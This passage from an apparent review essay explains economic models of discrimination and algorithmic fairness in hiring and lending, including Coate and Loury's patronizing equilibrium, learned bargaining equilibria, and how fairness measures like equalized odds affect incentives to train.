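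The argument is weaker against a permanent equal-pay rule. Kamp and Fish warn that an intervention to equalize resources may not last, which is plausible if it happens once and firms then resume bargaining as before. A continuously enforced rule would exclude the split of 78% and 7%, but it would still allow an equilibrium in which firms keep 92.9% of the surplus from every candidate, much like Fish and Stark's example of a firm that pays everyone equally badly.

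### Algorithms that learn to bargain

Kamp and Fish study how players could arrive at an unequal equilibrium, using a simpler game with two players, a fixed number of rounds and no outside options. In each round, the proposer makes an offer while the responder names the lowest offer they would accept. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Both players use Follow the Regularized Leader, a standard learning algorithm. At each step, it picks the strategy that would have earned the most against all the opponent's past moves, after subtracting a penalty for differing from a reference strategy. Under suitable settings it is "no-regret", meaning its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks to zero over time.

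In the one-round game, the players settle on the lowest of three numbers: the proposer's first offer, the lowest offer the responder would accept at the start, and the responder's reference point. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the responder ends up with 0.3. Any deal is better for the responder than none, so its algorithm learns to accept low offers, and the proposer's algorithm learns to make them.

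With two rounds, the responder can make a counteroffer, and starting positions matter even more. In Example 6, a firm learns to bargain separately with two equally good candidates, with δ = 0.9. It opens by offering each of them 0.5. If the algorithm works in steps of 0.05, the results are as follows:

| | Undemanding candidate | Demanding candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest first-round offer the candidate would accept at the start | 0.05 | 0.95 |
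| Candidate's planned second-round offer to the firm | everything | about 0.05 |
| Candidate's final share | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The algorithm's tie-breaking rule contributes to this. When several strategies would have done equally well, it picks the one with the highest offer or acceptance threshold. After the firm and the undemanding candidate agree in the first round, the firm's second-round threshold no longer affects its payoff, so the algorithm sets it to 1. That threshold acts as a threat to accept nothing less than the whole surplus, so the candidate has to take 0.05 or get nothing.

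Kamp and Fish also simulated the two-round game with many combinations of starting strategies, using steps of 1/16, a learning rate of 40 and 300 time steps. Every combination led to a Nash equilibrium, usually an unequal one. Proposers who started with low offers averaged about half the surplus or more if their initial second-round demands were high, but less than half if those demands were low.

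These results are preliminary. The no-regret proof uses a different penalty and learning rate from the proofs that the players' strategies converge, so no single version of the algorithm has both guarantees. Because players in the learning game cannot leave for another match, the results also do not show that algorithms would find the equilibria in Theorem 1.

Pricing research offers some evidence that algorithms can learn threats on their own. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two competing sellers whose algorithms were given only market prices and their own profits. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made a one-period departure from the high price unprofitable. This rate may not apply to wage bargaining, which has a different structure.

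### Starting demands and labels in practice

Starting demands also seem to matter in real hiring. On Hired.com, a recruitment platform for engineers, candidates post the salary they want before firms bid for them. Roussille, in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, compared men and women with similar résumés. Women asked for 2.9% less, firms bid 2.2% less for them, and their final offers were 1.4% lower. The difference in requested salaries accounted for all of the gap in bids and final offers. In 2018, the platform began pre-filling the salary box for some candidates with the median bid for similar candidates, and all three gaps fell to zero.

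Tadjfar and Wang attribute more of the wage gap to firms. In their model, a few discriminatory firms lead every firm to make low offers to women, because each firm expects women to have worse offers elsewhere. Changes in workers' behaviour can't close this gap. An experiment with recruiters supported the mechanism by finding that firms do expect other firms to offer women less. The mechanism is similar to the shared expectation in Theorem 1, except that it starts with some firms that actually discriminate.

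AI systems could influence starting demands too. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four language models to recommend target salaries for candidates who differed only in their names and pronouns. All four recommended less for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The study did not measure how candidates used the advice, but Roussille's results suggest that women who followed it could receive lower offers.

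A label alone can also change what people offer. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained over 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, although all the players were human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Participants didn't know their own labels, so those labelled as AI had no reason to start by asking for less. The gap barely changed over ten rounds, and there was little evidence that it was smaller when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. People who send an AI agent to negotiate for them might therefore lose money just because the other side knows it is an AI.

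### Software that negotiates or sets pay

The quality of the agent also matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 rather than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. As a buyer, Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12, but participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The experiment involved household goods rather than wages, and the price differences came from unequal bargaining skill, which Kamp and Fish's model excludes.

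Pay-setting software often leaves no room for negotiation. In 2023, Uber began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip in London. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers who volunteered their data. In the year after the change, most drivers earned less per hour, a small number earned more, and inequality between drivers increased. This comparison can't rule out other causes, and it doesn't show whether equally productive drivers received different pay. Similar software may be less common elsewhere. A review of 500 vendors of AI for managing workers, described in Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, identified 20 whose products were highly likely to set pay using data about individual workers.

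Software can also make pay more equal. In *What's My Employee Worth?*, Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia found that a tool showing firms the market salary for each job title reduced the spread of salaries by 25%. They conclude that some of the spread came from firms' uncertainty about what others were paying. But a shared benchmark can also create a consensus that sustains a bad equilibrium. Kamp and Fish give the example of landlords who trust an algorithm's estimate of the market rent. If enough of them charge that amount, it becomes the market rent. A salary benchmark could keep wages low in the same way.

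## Expected treatment shapes who becomes qualified

In Kamp and Fish's market, all the candidates are equally productive and only their pay differs. But people usually have to train before they can do a skilled job, and whether training is worthwhile depends on how employers will treat them afterwards. If members of a group expect employers to turn them down, fewer of them will train, and employers will then be right to expect less of the group. Economists studying statistical discrimination described this effect decades before anyone proposed fairness measures for algorithms.

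### When a test works better for one group

The economist Edmund Phelps (1972) started from a problem that every employer has. The employer can't see how productive an applicant is and has only a test score, which equals the applicant's productivity plus random error. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the applicant's own score and the average of the applicant's group. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, gives the formula:

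estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = σ²/(σ² + σ_ε²).

Here σ² is the variance of productivity within the group and σ_ε² is the variance of the test's error. The score gets less weight when the test is noisier.

Suppose productivity averages 50 with a variance of 100 in both groups, but the test's error has a variance of 25 for group A and 100 for group B. The weight on the score is then 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. An applicant who scores 70 has an estimated productivity of 66 in group A and 60 in group B. An applicant who scores 30 has an estimate of 34 in group A and 40 in group B. So the noisier test hurts strong applicants from group B and helps weak ones.

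If pay equals the estimate, both groups earn 50 on average, so the economists Aigner and Cain (1977) denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination at all. Their objection doesn't apply to hiring with a cut-off. If productivity and errors follow normal distributions, a firm that hires everyone with an estimate of at least 60 takes 13% of group A and 8% of group B. With a cut-off of 40, it takes 87% of group A and 92% of group B. The group that the test measures well is therefore more likely than the other to be hired for selective jobs and less likely to be hired for unselective ones.

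In Phelps's account, the groups must differ from the start, either in average productivity or in the quality of the test. Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that groups can start out identical and still diverge, because productivity is partly a choice. Patty and Penn call the two families of models "Phelpsian" and "Arrovian". A better test for group B would close a Phelpsian gap but not an Arrovian one, because in Arrovian models the test already works equally well for everybody.

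### How a belief makes itself true

In Arrow's model, employers pay one group less for the same work. In the model from *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993), both groups earn the same pay for a given job, but one group is less likely to get the better job. Coate and Loury reasoned that unequal pay for the same work flagrantly breaks the law and is fairly easy to detect, whereas unequal access to good jobs is more subtle.

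Their simplest example has a test with three possible results, and it works with the following numbers. Training costs differ from person to person and are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Getting the job is worth 1. People who train become qualified, and everyone takes the same test:

| Test result | Qualified people | Unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 40% | 0% |
| Unclear | 60% | 20% |
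| Clear fail | 0% | 80% |

A bad hire costs the employer three times what a good hire brings in, so it hires only people who are at least 75% likely to be qualified. A clear pass or a clear fail settles the matter. For an unclear result, the employer has to consider how common training is in the applicant's group. If a share b of the group has trained, an applicant with an unclear result is qualified with probability

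0.6b / (0.6b + 0.2(1 − b)),

which reaches 75% when b is one half.

Suppose employers believe that 80% of group A and 40% of group B have trained. An applicant with an unclear result then has a 92% chance of being qualified if they are in group A and a 67% chance if they are in group B. Employers hire applicants with unclear results only from group A.

In group A, a trained person is certain to get the job and an untrained person has a 20% chance, so training is worth 0.8. The 80% of the group whose training costs are below 0.8 therefore train. In group B, a trained person gets the job only with a clear pass, which happens 40% of the time, and an untrained person never gets it. Training is worth 0.4, so 40% of the group trains. Employers' beliefs about both groups turn out to be correct. Employers hire 84% of group A and 16% of group B, although the two groups had the same training costs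 and took the same test.

### Why no employer can fix it alone

Here there is no mistake for an experiment to reveal, unlike in Fish and Stark's pessimistic case, where a candidate could discover the mistake by refusing one offer. An employer that experimented by hiring people from group B whose results were unclear would find that a third of them were unqualified. If a good hire earns 1 and a bad one costs 3, the employer would lose 0.33 per person on average and conclude that its old policy was right.

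The experiment wouldn't encourage anyone to train either, because people choose whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene. Small errors of judgement don't change the equilibrium, since employers would have to raise their estimate for group B from 40% to 50% before they changed whom they hired.

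The outcome is also wasteful. After training costs, the average member of group A gains 0.52 and the average member of group B gains 0.08. An employer earns 0.68 per applicant from group A and only 0.16 from group B. If group B moved to the better equilibrium, its members and the employers would gain, and group A would lose nothing. This last result depends on fixed wages. As Onuchic explains, Moro and Norman (2004) let wages adjust and found that the favoured group can profit from discrimination against the other, which gives it a reason to resist change.

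### Which tests notice the gap

The employer applies the same 75% cut-off to accurate probabilities for both groups. Many people would call that equal treatment, and an auditor who checked only for calibration and a common cut-off would approve. Predictive parity fails, because everyone the employer hires from group B is qualified, compared with 95% of those it hires from group A, but the direction of this gap could mislead the auditor.

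Equalized odds detects the problem, because the employer hires all the qualified people in group A but only 40% of those in group B. Statistical parity also detects it, so the example does not support the strong claim. Difficulties arise when someone tries to enforce one of these measures.

A simpler remedy would be to forbid employers to consider group membership. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, 76% of all applicants have trained, and someone with an unclear result is about 90% likely to be qualified. Employers would hire on unclear results in both groups, and group B would soon train at the same rate as group A. (If group B made up more than three quarters of applicants, a group-blind employer would refuse unclear results from everyone, and training in group A would fall to 40%.)

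Coate and Loury accept that a group-blind rule would give both groups the same reason to train. They set the rule aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer sees. An outsider can see whom a firm promotes, but can't easily tell whether two tenure committees applied the same standard. This objection may be weaker for a classifier, since an inspector can rerun it on recorded applications.

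### How equal hiring rates can make things worse

Suppose instead that the law requires statistical parity and that group B makes up 10% of applicants. The policy works as its supporters hope in one equilibrium, where employers expect 80% of each group to train, hire applicants from both groups whose results are unclear, and end up hiring 84% of each group. The law could then lapse without anyone changing their behavior.

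At first, however, only 40% of group B has trained. With 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, an employer can narrow the gap in hiring rates by one percentage point by hiring one more person from group B who clearly failed, which loses it 3. It can also do so by turning away nine people from group A with unclear results, each worth 0.69 on average, which loses it 6.2. The employer loses less by hiring the person who failed as long as group B makes up less than about 19% of applicants.

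So the employer keeps its standard for group A. In group B it hires everyone with a clear pass or an unclear result, who make up 52% of the group, and two thirds of those who clearly failed, which brings the total to 84%. An untrained member of group B now has a 73% chance of getting the job. Training raises that chance by only 27 percentage points, so only 27% of the next cohort train. To keep hiring rates equal, the employer has to accept even more people who failed. The share who train falls to 22% and then settles at 20%, at which point the employer hires three quarters of the group B members who clearly failed.

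Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The table compares it with the situation before the law:

| | Group A | Group B before the law | Group B, patronizing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Overall chance of getting the job | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Chance for a qualified person | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Chance for an unqualified person | 20% | 0% | 80% |
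| Share of hires who are qualified | 95% | 100% | 24% |

The patronizing equilibrium satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity but violates equalized odds. The incentive to train is the difference between a qualified and an unqualified person's chances of being selected, so a rule that made both chances equal across groups would give the two groups the same incentive.

With these numbers, the patronizing equilibrium is also the only stable one. If employers expected 79% of group B to have trained instead of 80%, they would hire a few people who clearly failed. The share who train would fall to 76%, then to 67%, and eventually to 20%. Repealing the law at that point would undo its gains. Employers would correctly believe that few members of group B had trained and would hire only people who clearly passed, which would restore the original equilibrium in which 40% train.

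In the model, group B does best of all in the patronizing equilibrium. Its members gain 0.82 on average, compared with 0.52 in group A, because most of them get the job without paying for training. The employer loses 1.72 per applicant from group B. Coate and Loury consider the outcome a failure because employers still have a low opinion of group B, with good reason, and because the law can never end. Someone who cares mainly about who holds the good jobs might accept a permanent law. However, the model leaves out what happens after hiring, and colleagues' distrust or early dismissal could easily outweigh the saving on training.

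### When the policy works

Coate and Loury also identify conditions under which equal hiring rates always remove the stereotype. Roughly, either the test must reveal little about who has trained, or training must be a poor investment for the average worker even at the strongest incentive. Neither holds in the example, because a clear fail proves that someone did not train, and the average cost of training is 0.5, below the strongest incentive of 0.8.

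The same logic can cause harm even when employers start with no stereotype. If group B trains less because its schools are worse, a modest hiring preference for its members can widen the skill gap, because they can more easily get the job without training.

Coate and Loury therefore think rewarding workers directly for advancing is more reliable than making employers promote them. Suppose the government paid a bonus of 0.3 to each member of group B who got the job. Under the old hiring policy, training would be worth 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, so 52% would train, just enough for employers to start hiring on unclear results. Training would then be worth more than 1, so everyone would train. When the bonus ended, 80% of group B would still train and employers would still hire on unclear results. A bonus of 0.2 would fail, because only 48% would train and employers would not change their policy.

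### A parity rule for first jobs only

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, are more hopeful about statistical parity, provided it applies only where people enter the labour market. In their model, workers decide how much to invest in education and then apply for temporary jobs, where firms must hire the same share of each group. Workers who get these jobs then move to a permanent market, where firms have no such requirement and choose people with a record of good work.

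The groups have the same spread of ability, but education costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation. Hu and Chen define reputation as the share of all a group's members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs, and they cite evidence that a group's social standing affects the resources available to its members. Because of this difference in cost, they think individual fairness isn't enough. A firm that treats everyone with the same education alike requires more ability from people whose education cost more, and the unequal outcome can persist.

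Under the parity rule, firms set a lower education requirement for the disadvantaged group, and the people they hire from each group have the same spread of ability. The good work of those hired from the disadvantaged group raises its reputation, which makes education easier to get for the group's next generation. The two requirements move closer together, and Hu and Chen prove that both groups end up with the same reputation. By then, firms would hire the same way without the rule.

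The lower requirement does not discourage training in Hu and Chen's model the way it did in Coate and Loury's, because firms can see how much education each applicant has and reject anyone below the requirement for their group. Nobody gets a skilled job without investing, whereas untrained people had an 80% chance of getting one in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. Hu and Chen's permanent market adds a further incentive to invest, because the standard there is the same for both groups.

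The remedy therefore depends on firms observing investment well, which they often can't do. The proof also assumes that a gap in reputation never produces a larger gap in the share of people who are qualified. That assumption might not hold if education costs rose steeply as a group's reputation fell, and the two groups might then not converge.

Hu and Chen also prove that the final outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than under group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination. They assume that firms in the permanent market want more skilled workers than they can find and that wages are already at their maximum. Some members of the advantaged group still lose their place in the temporary market under the rule, although Hu and Chen argue that these people would not have met the standard for a permanent job anyway. The result also covers only the final outcome, and Hu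 and Chen acknowledge that outcomes along the way may not be fair by any definition.

### Employers choose whom to look at closely

The difference in information that Phelps took as given can result from how employers treat people. Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, study an employer who must promote either Michael or Wendy. Learning which of them is more productive takes attention. In one example, Michael works hard and has an 80% chance of being productive, while Wendy makes less effort and has a 60% chance. The employer's best policy is to promote Michael 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% when they are equally productive, and 9% when Wendy is more productive.

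Under this policy, extra effort improves Michael's chances more than it would Wendy's, so it can make sense for him to work hard and for her not to. The employer loses little by favouring Michael. The promoted person's average productivity is 0.90, compared with 0.92 if information were free.

Discrimination of this kind arises when information is moderately expensive, and it can be the most profitable equilibrium for the employer. That makes it harder to end than the discrimination in Coate and Loury's model, where employers would like group B to train more. But a quota that gives both candidates the same chance of promotion eliminates the discriminatory equilibria in this model without creating patronizing ones. Whether statistical parity backfires therefore depends on details such as how employers gather information and whether candidates compete for the same post.

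Buyers' attention can have a similar effect on platforms that publish ratings. In the preliminary paper *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, Che, Kim and Zhong (2019) assume that the rating algorithm treats both groups identically and that sellers' quality shifts between high and low over time. Each sale gives the platform a chance to correct an outdated rating. If buyers prefer well-rated sellers from group 1, those sellers make more sales, so the platform is quicker to detect any whose quality has fallen.

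For example, suppose a seller's quality changes once a year on average and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. Among sellers with a good rating, 83% of those who make eight sales a year are high quality, compared with 67% of those who make two. Buyers are then right to prefer group 1, even though the same algorithm rated everyone, an audit of that algorithm alone would find nothing wrong, and no seller chose to invest less.

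### Do these equilibria occur?

In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested whether people in a laboratory fall into a patronizing equilibrium when the incentives favor it. They easily reproduced the good equilibrium but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. They attribute this to a certainty effect, people's tendency to pay extra for a guaranteed outcome.

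That explanation fits the worked example, where training raises the chance of getting the job from 80% to 100%. A cautious person might pay more than 0.2 to be certain of getting it. If this led more than an additional 20% of group B to train, the patronizing equilibrium would disappear. But paying a small, known cost in a laboratory is quite different from deciding to spend years on a qualification.

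Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that employers reward qualifications less for some groups. Che and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received more calls from employers, and a better résumé increased calls by more when the name sounded white. In Coate and Loury's model, this difference in rewards leads group B to train less. But the applicants were invented, so the experiment can't show whether real people notice the difference or train less because of it.

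*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) followed 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts over 4,371 shifts in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer program set their schedules, so they worked with different managers on different days and did not choose which ones. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures whether people sort words faster when North African names share a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent" than when French names do.

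Glover and colleagues then looked at how each cashier's work changed from one manager to another. They compared the change for minority cashiers, whose names suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origin, with the change for everyone else. When a manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers did worse on several measures:

| | Effect on minority cashiers | Average for all cashiers |
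|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1 percentage point higher | 1.6% |
| Time at work, relative to schedule | 3.3 minutes less | about 0 |
| Items scanned per minute | 0.28 fewer | 18.5 |
| Time between customers | 1.2 seconds longer | 28.7 seconds |

Eliminating manager bias would raise minority cashiers' pay by an estimated 2.5%, mostly because the cashiers would miss fewer days and stay late more often. The true effects may be larger, since the implicit association test is a noisy measure of managers' bias.

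The likely cause is neglect more than hostility. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, but did not report that those managers disliked them. Cashiers in general worked better under managers they remembered. Only half of the workers responded to the survey, so this explanation is less certain than the effects.

These results show that a manager's low expectations can produce the poor performance the manager expects, but not that discrimination reduces training. The same cashiers performed better or worse from one day to the next, and Glover and colleagues point out that any skills workers had learned would carry over from one manager to another. The researchers also had no data on which cashiers received a longer contract, so they could not follow the effect into later careers.

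The study shows how performance records can mislead an auditor. Under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers, but over all shifts the two groups performed about equally well. This is what one would expect if the chain had held minority applicants to a higher standard and biased managers had then lowered the performance of those it hired. An auditor who saw only the overall averages might conclude that the chain had held both groups to the same standard. A hiring model trained on the same records would underestimate how well minority applicants could do under a manager who paid attention to them.

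## Which fairness measures still work when qualification responds to the rule

Whether a person gains by training depends on two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is a qualified person's chance of acceptance, and the false positive rate (FPR) is an unqualified person's chance. If acceptance is worth r and becoming qualified costs c, it pays to become qualified when

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

In the example with clear and unclear test results, r was 1, and the two rates differed by 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

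### What each measure does to the incentive

Patty and Penn see value in new fairness measures that account for how people change in response to a rule. Of the existing measures, equalized odds comes closest to doing this, because it gives both groups the same incentive to train if acceptance is worth the same to everyone.

The other group measures allow incentives to differ between groups. The patronizing equilibrium satisfied both statistical parity and equal opportunity, yet training was worth 0.8 to group A and 0.2 to group B. Predictive parity also allows a gap. Suppose the employer hires everyone in group A with a clear pass, but only a random half of those in group B with a clear pass. Everyone it hires is qualified, so predictive parity holds, but training is worth 0.4 to group A and 0.2 to group B.

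Incentives to train can be equal across groups because they are all zero. For example, an employer that hired entirely by lottery would satisfy equalized odds, but nobody would have a reason to train.

### The rule that encourages the most people

In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) looked for the rule that gives people the strongest incentive to behave well, using the example of a court that wants to minimize crime. People in the model commit a crime if they gain more from it than from their alternatives, after allowing for the added risk of punishment. That added risk is the chance of conviction if guilty minus the chance if innocent. The two groups differ in their alternatives, such as access to legal work, but the evidence is equally informative about both.

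Committing a crime adds the most to a person's risk of conviction when the court convicts on exactly those kinds of evidence that are more common among guilty people than among innocent ones. This standard doesn't depend on how many people in a group commit crimes or how else they could earn a living. The court therefore applies the same standard to both groups, and each error rate is equal across them. Jung and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.1.

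They write that the model applies just as easily to lending and employment. In the hiring version, the reward of a job replaces the threat of punishment, and the aim is to get as many people as possible to train. The best rule is to hire on every test result that is more common among trained people than untrained ones. Employers would therefore hire people with a clear pass, which 40% of trained people and no untrained people get, and people with an unclear result, which 60% of trained people and 20% of untrained people get. They would not hire people with a clear fail. If employers followed this rule for both groups, training in group B would rise from 40% to 80%.

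The change costs employers money at first. Among 100 applicants from group B, of whom 40 have trained, hiring on unclear results adds 24 qualified people and 12 unqualified ones. Each qualified hire earns the employer 1 unit and each unqualified hire loses 3, so earnings from the group fall from 16 to 4. Once 80% have trained, earnings rise to 68, and employers would keep the new policy even if no rule required it.

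That favorable result depends on the two groups having the same training costs. Suppose costs in group B run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. If employers hire on unclear results, only 40% of the group now trains, and if they hire only on clear passes, 20% does. Employers earn 4 per 100 applicants under the first policy and 8 under the second. They would therefore choose the second, under which half as many people train, even after accounting for everyone's response. Jung and colleagues' theorem identifies the best rule for a government that wants more trained people, but a profit-seeking employer may not want to adopt it.

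The same example shows why the theorem supports equalized odds over two other standards, a common probability cut-off and predictive parity. With 40% of group B trained, a common cut-off of 75% would again reject the group's applicants with unclear results. The rule that encourages the most training violates predictive parity, since 95% of hires from group A are qualified but only 77% of hires from group B. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's base rate helps to predict who is qualified, but no individual controls it. Using it makes hiring depend less on what applicants do and more on their group.

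### When the test works better for one group

The theorem holds only if people respond rationally to the rule, the decision-maker sees evidence about both groups equally often, and the evidence depends only on what a person did, not on their group. Jung and colleagues accept that the last two conditions rarely hold exactly.

Unequal access to interviews would violate the second condition. If an employer interviews 90% of group A and 50% of group B, rejects everyone else, and treats interviewees alike, then training is worth 0.72 in group A and 0.40 in group B. An auditor who looked only at interviewees would find that equalized odds held.

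The third condition fails when a test works less well for one group. Suppose the largest possible difference between the two rates is 0.8 for group A but only 0.5 for group B. Equalized odds then requires the employer to judge group A less accurately than it could, so training in group A falls from 80% to 50%, while group B gains nothing. For a broad family of tests, including those with normally distributed errors, Jung and colleagues prove that equalizing only one of the error rates does better than equalizing the incentive. With such tests, equal opportunity would encourage more training than equalized odds, but less than having no constraint.

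Jung and colleagues therefore suggest treating a violation of equalized odds as a sign that the evidence about applicants may be flawed, and checking that evidence before constraining the decision rule. A better test for group B would increase that group's incentive to qualify without reducing anyone else's.

They also consider equalized odds easy for a regulator to check, because the regulator doesn't have to find the least qualified person the firm accepted from each group. This advantage is smaller in hiring and lending, because the regulator would need to know how many rejected applicants were qualified, and firms rarely find that out.

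### Satisfying equalized odds and predictive parity together

If training costs differ between groups, equal incentives still produce unequal base rates, and predictive parity fails. Penn and Patty show that an institution can satisfy both measures if it can also change r, the value of acceptance, which they call the stakes. This works only if people actually become qualified. If they only change what appears on their applications, base rates don't change and the two measures still conflict.

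Their method first uses a lottery to equalize the two groups' true and false positive rates. Suppose 90% of qualified and 30% of unqualified people in group A score above a cut-off, compared with 80% and 40% in group B. The institution could accept everyone above the cut-off in group B, and in group A accept 87% of those above it and 20% of those below it. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. Next, the institution raises the stakes for the group with higher costs until equal shares of both groups become qualified. Because the groups now have equal base rates and equal error rates, predictive parity also holds.

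Penn and Patty add two requirements about consequences. Equal stakes means the same decision is worth the same to both groups. Aligned incentives means the rule never leaves fewer people qualified than there would be with no reward. They prove in Theorem 1 that a rule can always satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and aligned incentives together, though it may have to violate equal stakes to do so.

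By Corollary 2, if at every level of cost a smaller share of group B than of group A falls below it, no single reward can lead equal shares of both groups to qualify, so the stakes must differ. Otherwise, some single reward can, but it may be negative. All four requirements can be met only if both groups have the same share of people below some cost of zero or more.

Three examples from Penn and Patty show the possible outcomes. The costs of qualifying follow normal distributions, and a person with a negative cost would qualify without any reward. The rewards below assume a difference of 0.4 between the true and false positive rates, as in the lottery above.

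| | Stakes must differ | Equal stakes, more people qualify | Equal stakes, fewer people qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's costs: average (standard deviation) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Group B's costs: average (standard deviation) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | −1 (1) |
| Share qualified with no reward, A and B | 50%, 16% | 50%, 16% | 50%, 84% |
| Reward for acceptance, A and B | 0, 2.5 | 5, 5 | −5, −5 |
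| Share qualified in both groups | 50% | 84% | 16% |

In the left-hand column, acceptance is worth nothing to group A. Penn and Patty chose zero for simplicity, and any reward for group A would work as long as group B's was 2.5 higher. If both groups instead received a reward of 2.5, 84% of group A and 50% of group B would qualify. Among those accepted, 91% of group A and 67% of group B would be qualified.

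The middle column avoids the trade-off only when the reward for acceptance is right, though Penn and Patty stress that small changes in the groups' costs do not undo the result. If acceptance were worth 2.5 to everyone, 69% of group A and 50% of group B would qualify, and predictive parity would fail again. A market wage would match the required reward only by luck. The right-hand column meets the statistical tests by punishing people for qualifying, which few people would call fair.

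Public policy already sets different stakes for different people, as in Penn and Patty's examples of means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. In hiring, the obvious way to change the stakes is to pay one group more for the same job, which Coate and Loury regarded as a flagrant breach of the law. A government could pay the difference instead, as with the bonus Coate and Loury proposed for members of group B who got the job. That bonus could end once employers' beliefs had changed, because qualifying was equally hard for both groups. Here qualifying is permanently harder for one group, so the bonus would have to be permanent.

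A subsidy for training would avoid the problem. In the left-hand example, paying 1 to each member of group B who qualifies would give both groups the same costs, so a single reward would be enough. Penn and Patty reply that institutions can usually adjust the consequences of their decisions more easily than people's private costs, which they may not observe. They credit Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) with a more optimistic version of the idea, in which the groups become alike over time.

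### One cut-off for two different groups

Employers often have to use one rule for everyone, even when the same score means different things in different groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to this situation. In each round, the employer picks its most profitable rule, and the next cohort decides whether to train.

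Suppose unqualified members of group A score anywhere from 0 to 70 and qualified ones from 70 to 100, while in group B the dividing line is 50. Coaching might produce such a gap. The groups are the same size, a bad hire costs as much as a good one brings in, the job is worth 0.5, and training costs run from 0 to 1 in both groups. Three common cut-offs are then equilibria:

| Cut-off | Group A trains | Group B trains | Stable? |
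|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 30% | yes |
| 58 | 42% | 42% | no |
| 50 | 36% | 50% | yes |

At a cut-off of 70, the employer judges group A perfectly but rejects 40% of qualified people in group B, so fewer people in group B train. This gives the employer little reason to lower the cut-off. The balanced equilibrium doesn't last because if slightly more of group B trained, the employer would lose more by rejecting its members. It would lower the cut-off to 50, and group B would then train even more. Two groups with identical training costs therefore end up unequal, and which one does worse depends on their history.

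Separate cut-offs of 70 for group A and 50 for group B would solve the problem here. Each would perfectly separate qualified from unqualified applicants, half of each group would train, and equalized odds would hold. But an applicant who scored 60 would get the job only if they came from group B. When equally qualified people from different groups score differently, giving both groups the same incentive to train may therefore require treating the same score differently depending on the applicant's group.

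Separate rules can also backfire when no cut-off perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants, even within one group. The employer may settle on a rule that discourages training in the group that currently trains less. This happened to group B in the example with unclear results, where a group-blind rule would have encouraged more of the group to train. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation using American credit score distributions. With evenly spread training costs, separate rules raised the qualified share among white and Asian people and lowered it among Black and Hispanic people. These differences were under three percentage points, but they were large with other cost distributions. The researchers warn that their assumptions may not fit lending and that the results are not policy advice.

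Subsidizing training was more dependable. Liu and colleagues prove that lower training costs always create an equilibrium with a higher qualified share, even when the test is imperfect, but they do not prove that people will reach it. In one simulation, a very large subsidy for Black applicants made the qualified share cycle up and down, averaging lower than with a smaller subsidy. Large subsidies for one group sometimes reduced training in the others.

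### When loans leave borrowers worse off

A fairness rule can also change who is qualified even when nobody makes a strategic choice. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, each borrower's chance of repaying depends on their credit score, not on a decision to become creditworthy. In the simulations, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds.

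A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 80%. A bank that simply maximizes profit is therefore more cautious than the borrowers' interests require, and its loans raise the average score. Statistical parity may push it too far the other way. Suppose that in group B, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance, and the other half have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first:

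| Share of group B that gets a loan | Average change in score across group B |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable for the bank) | +10.5 |
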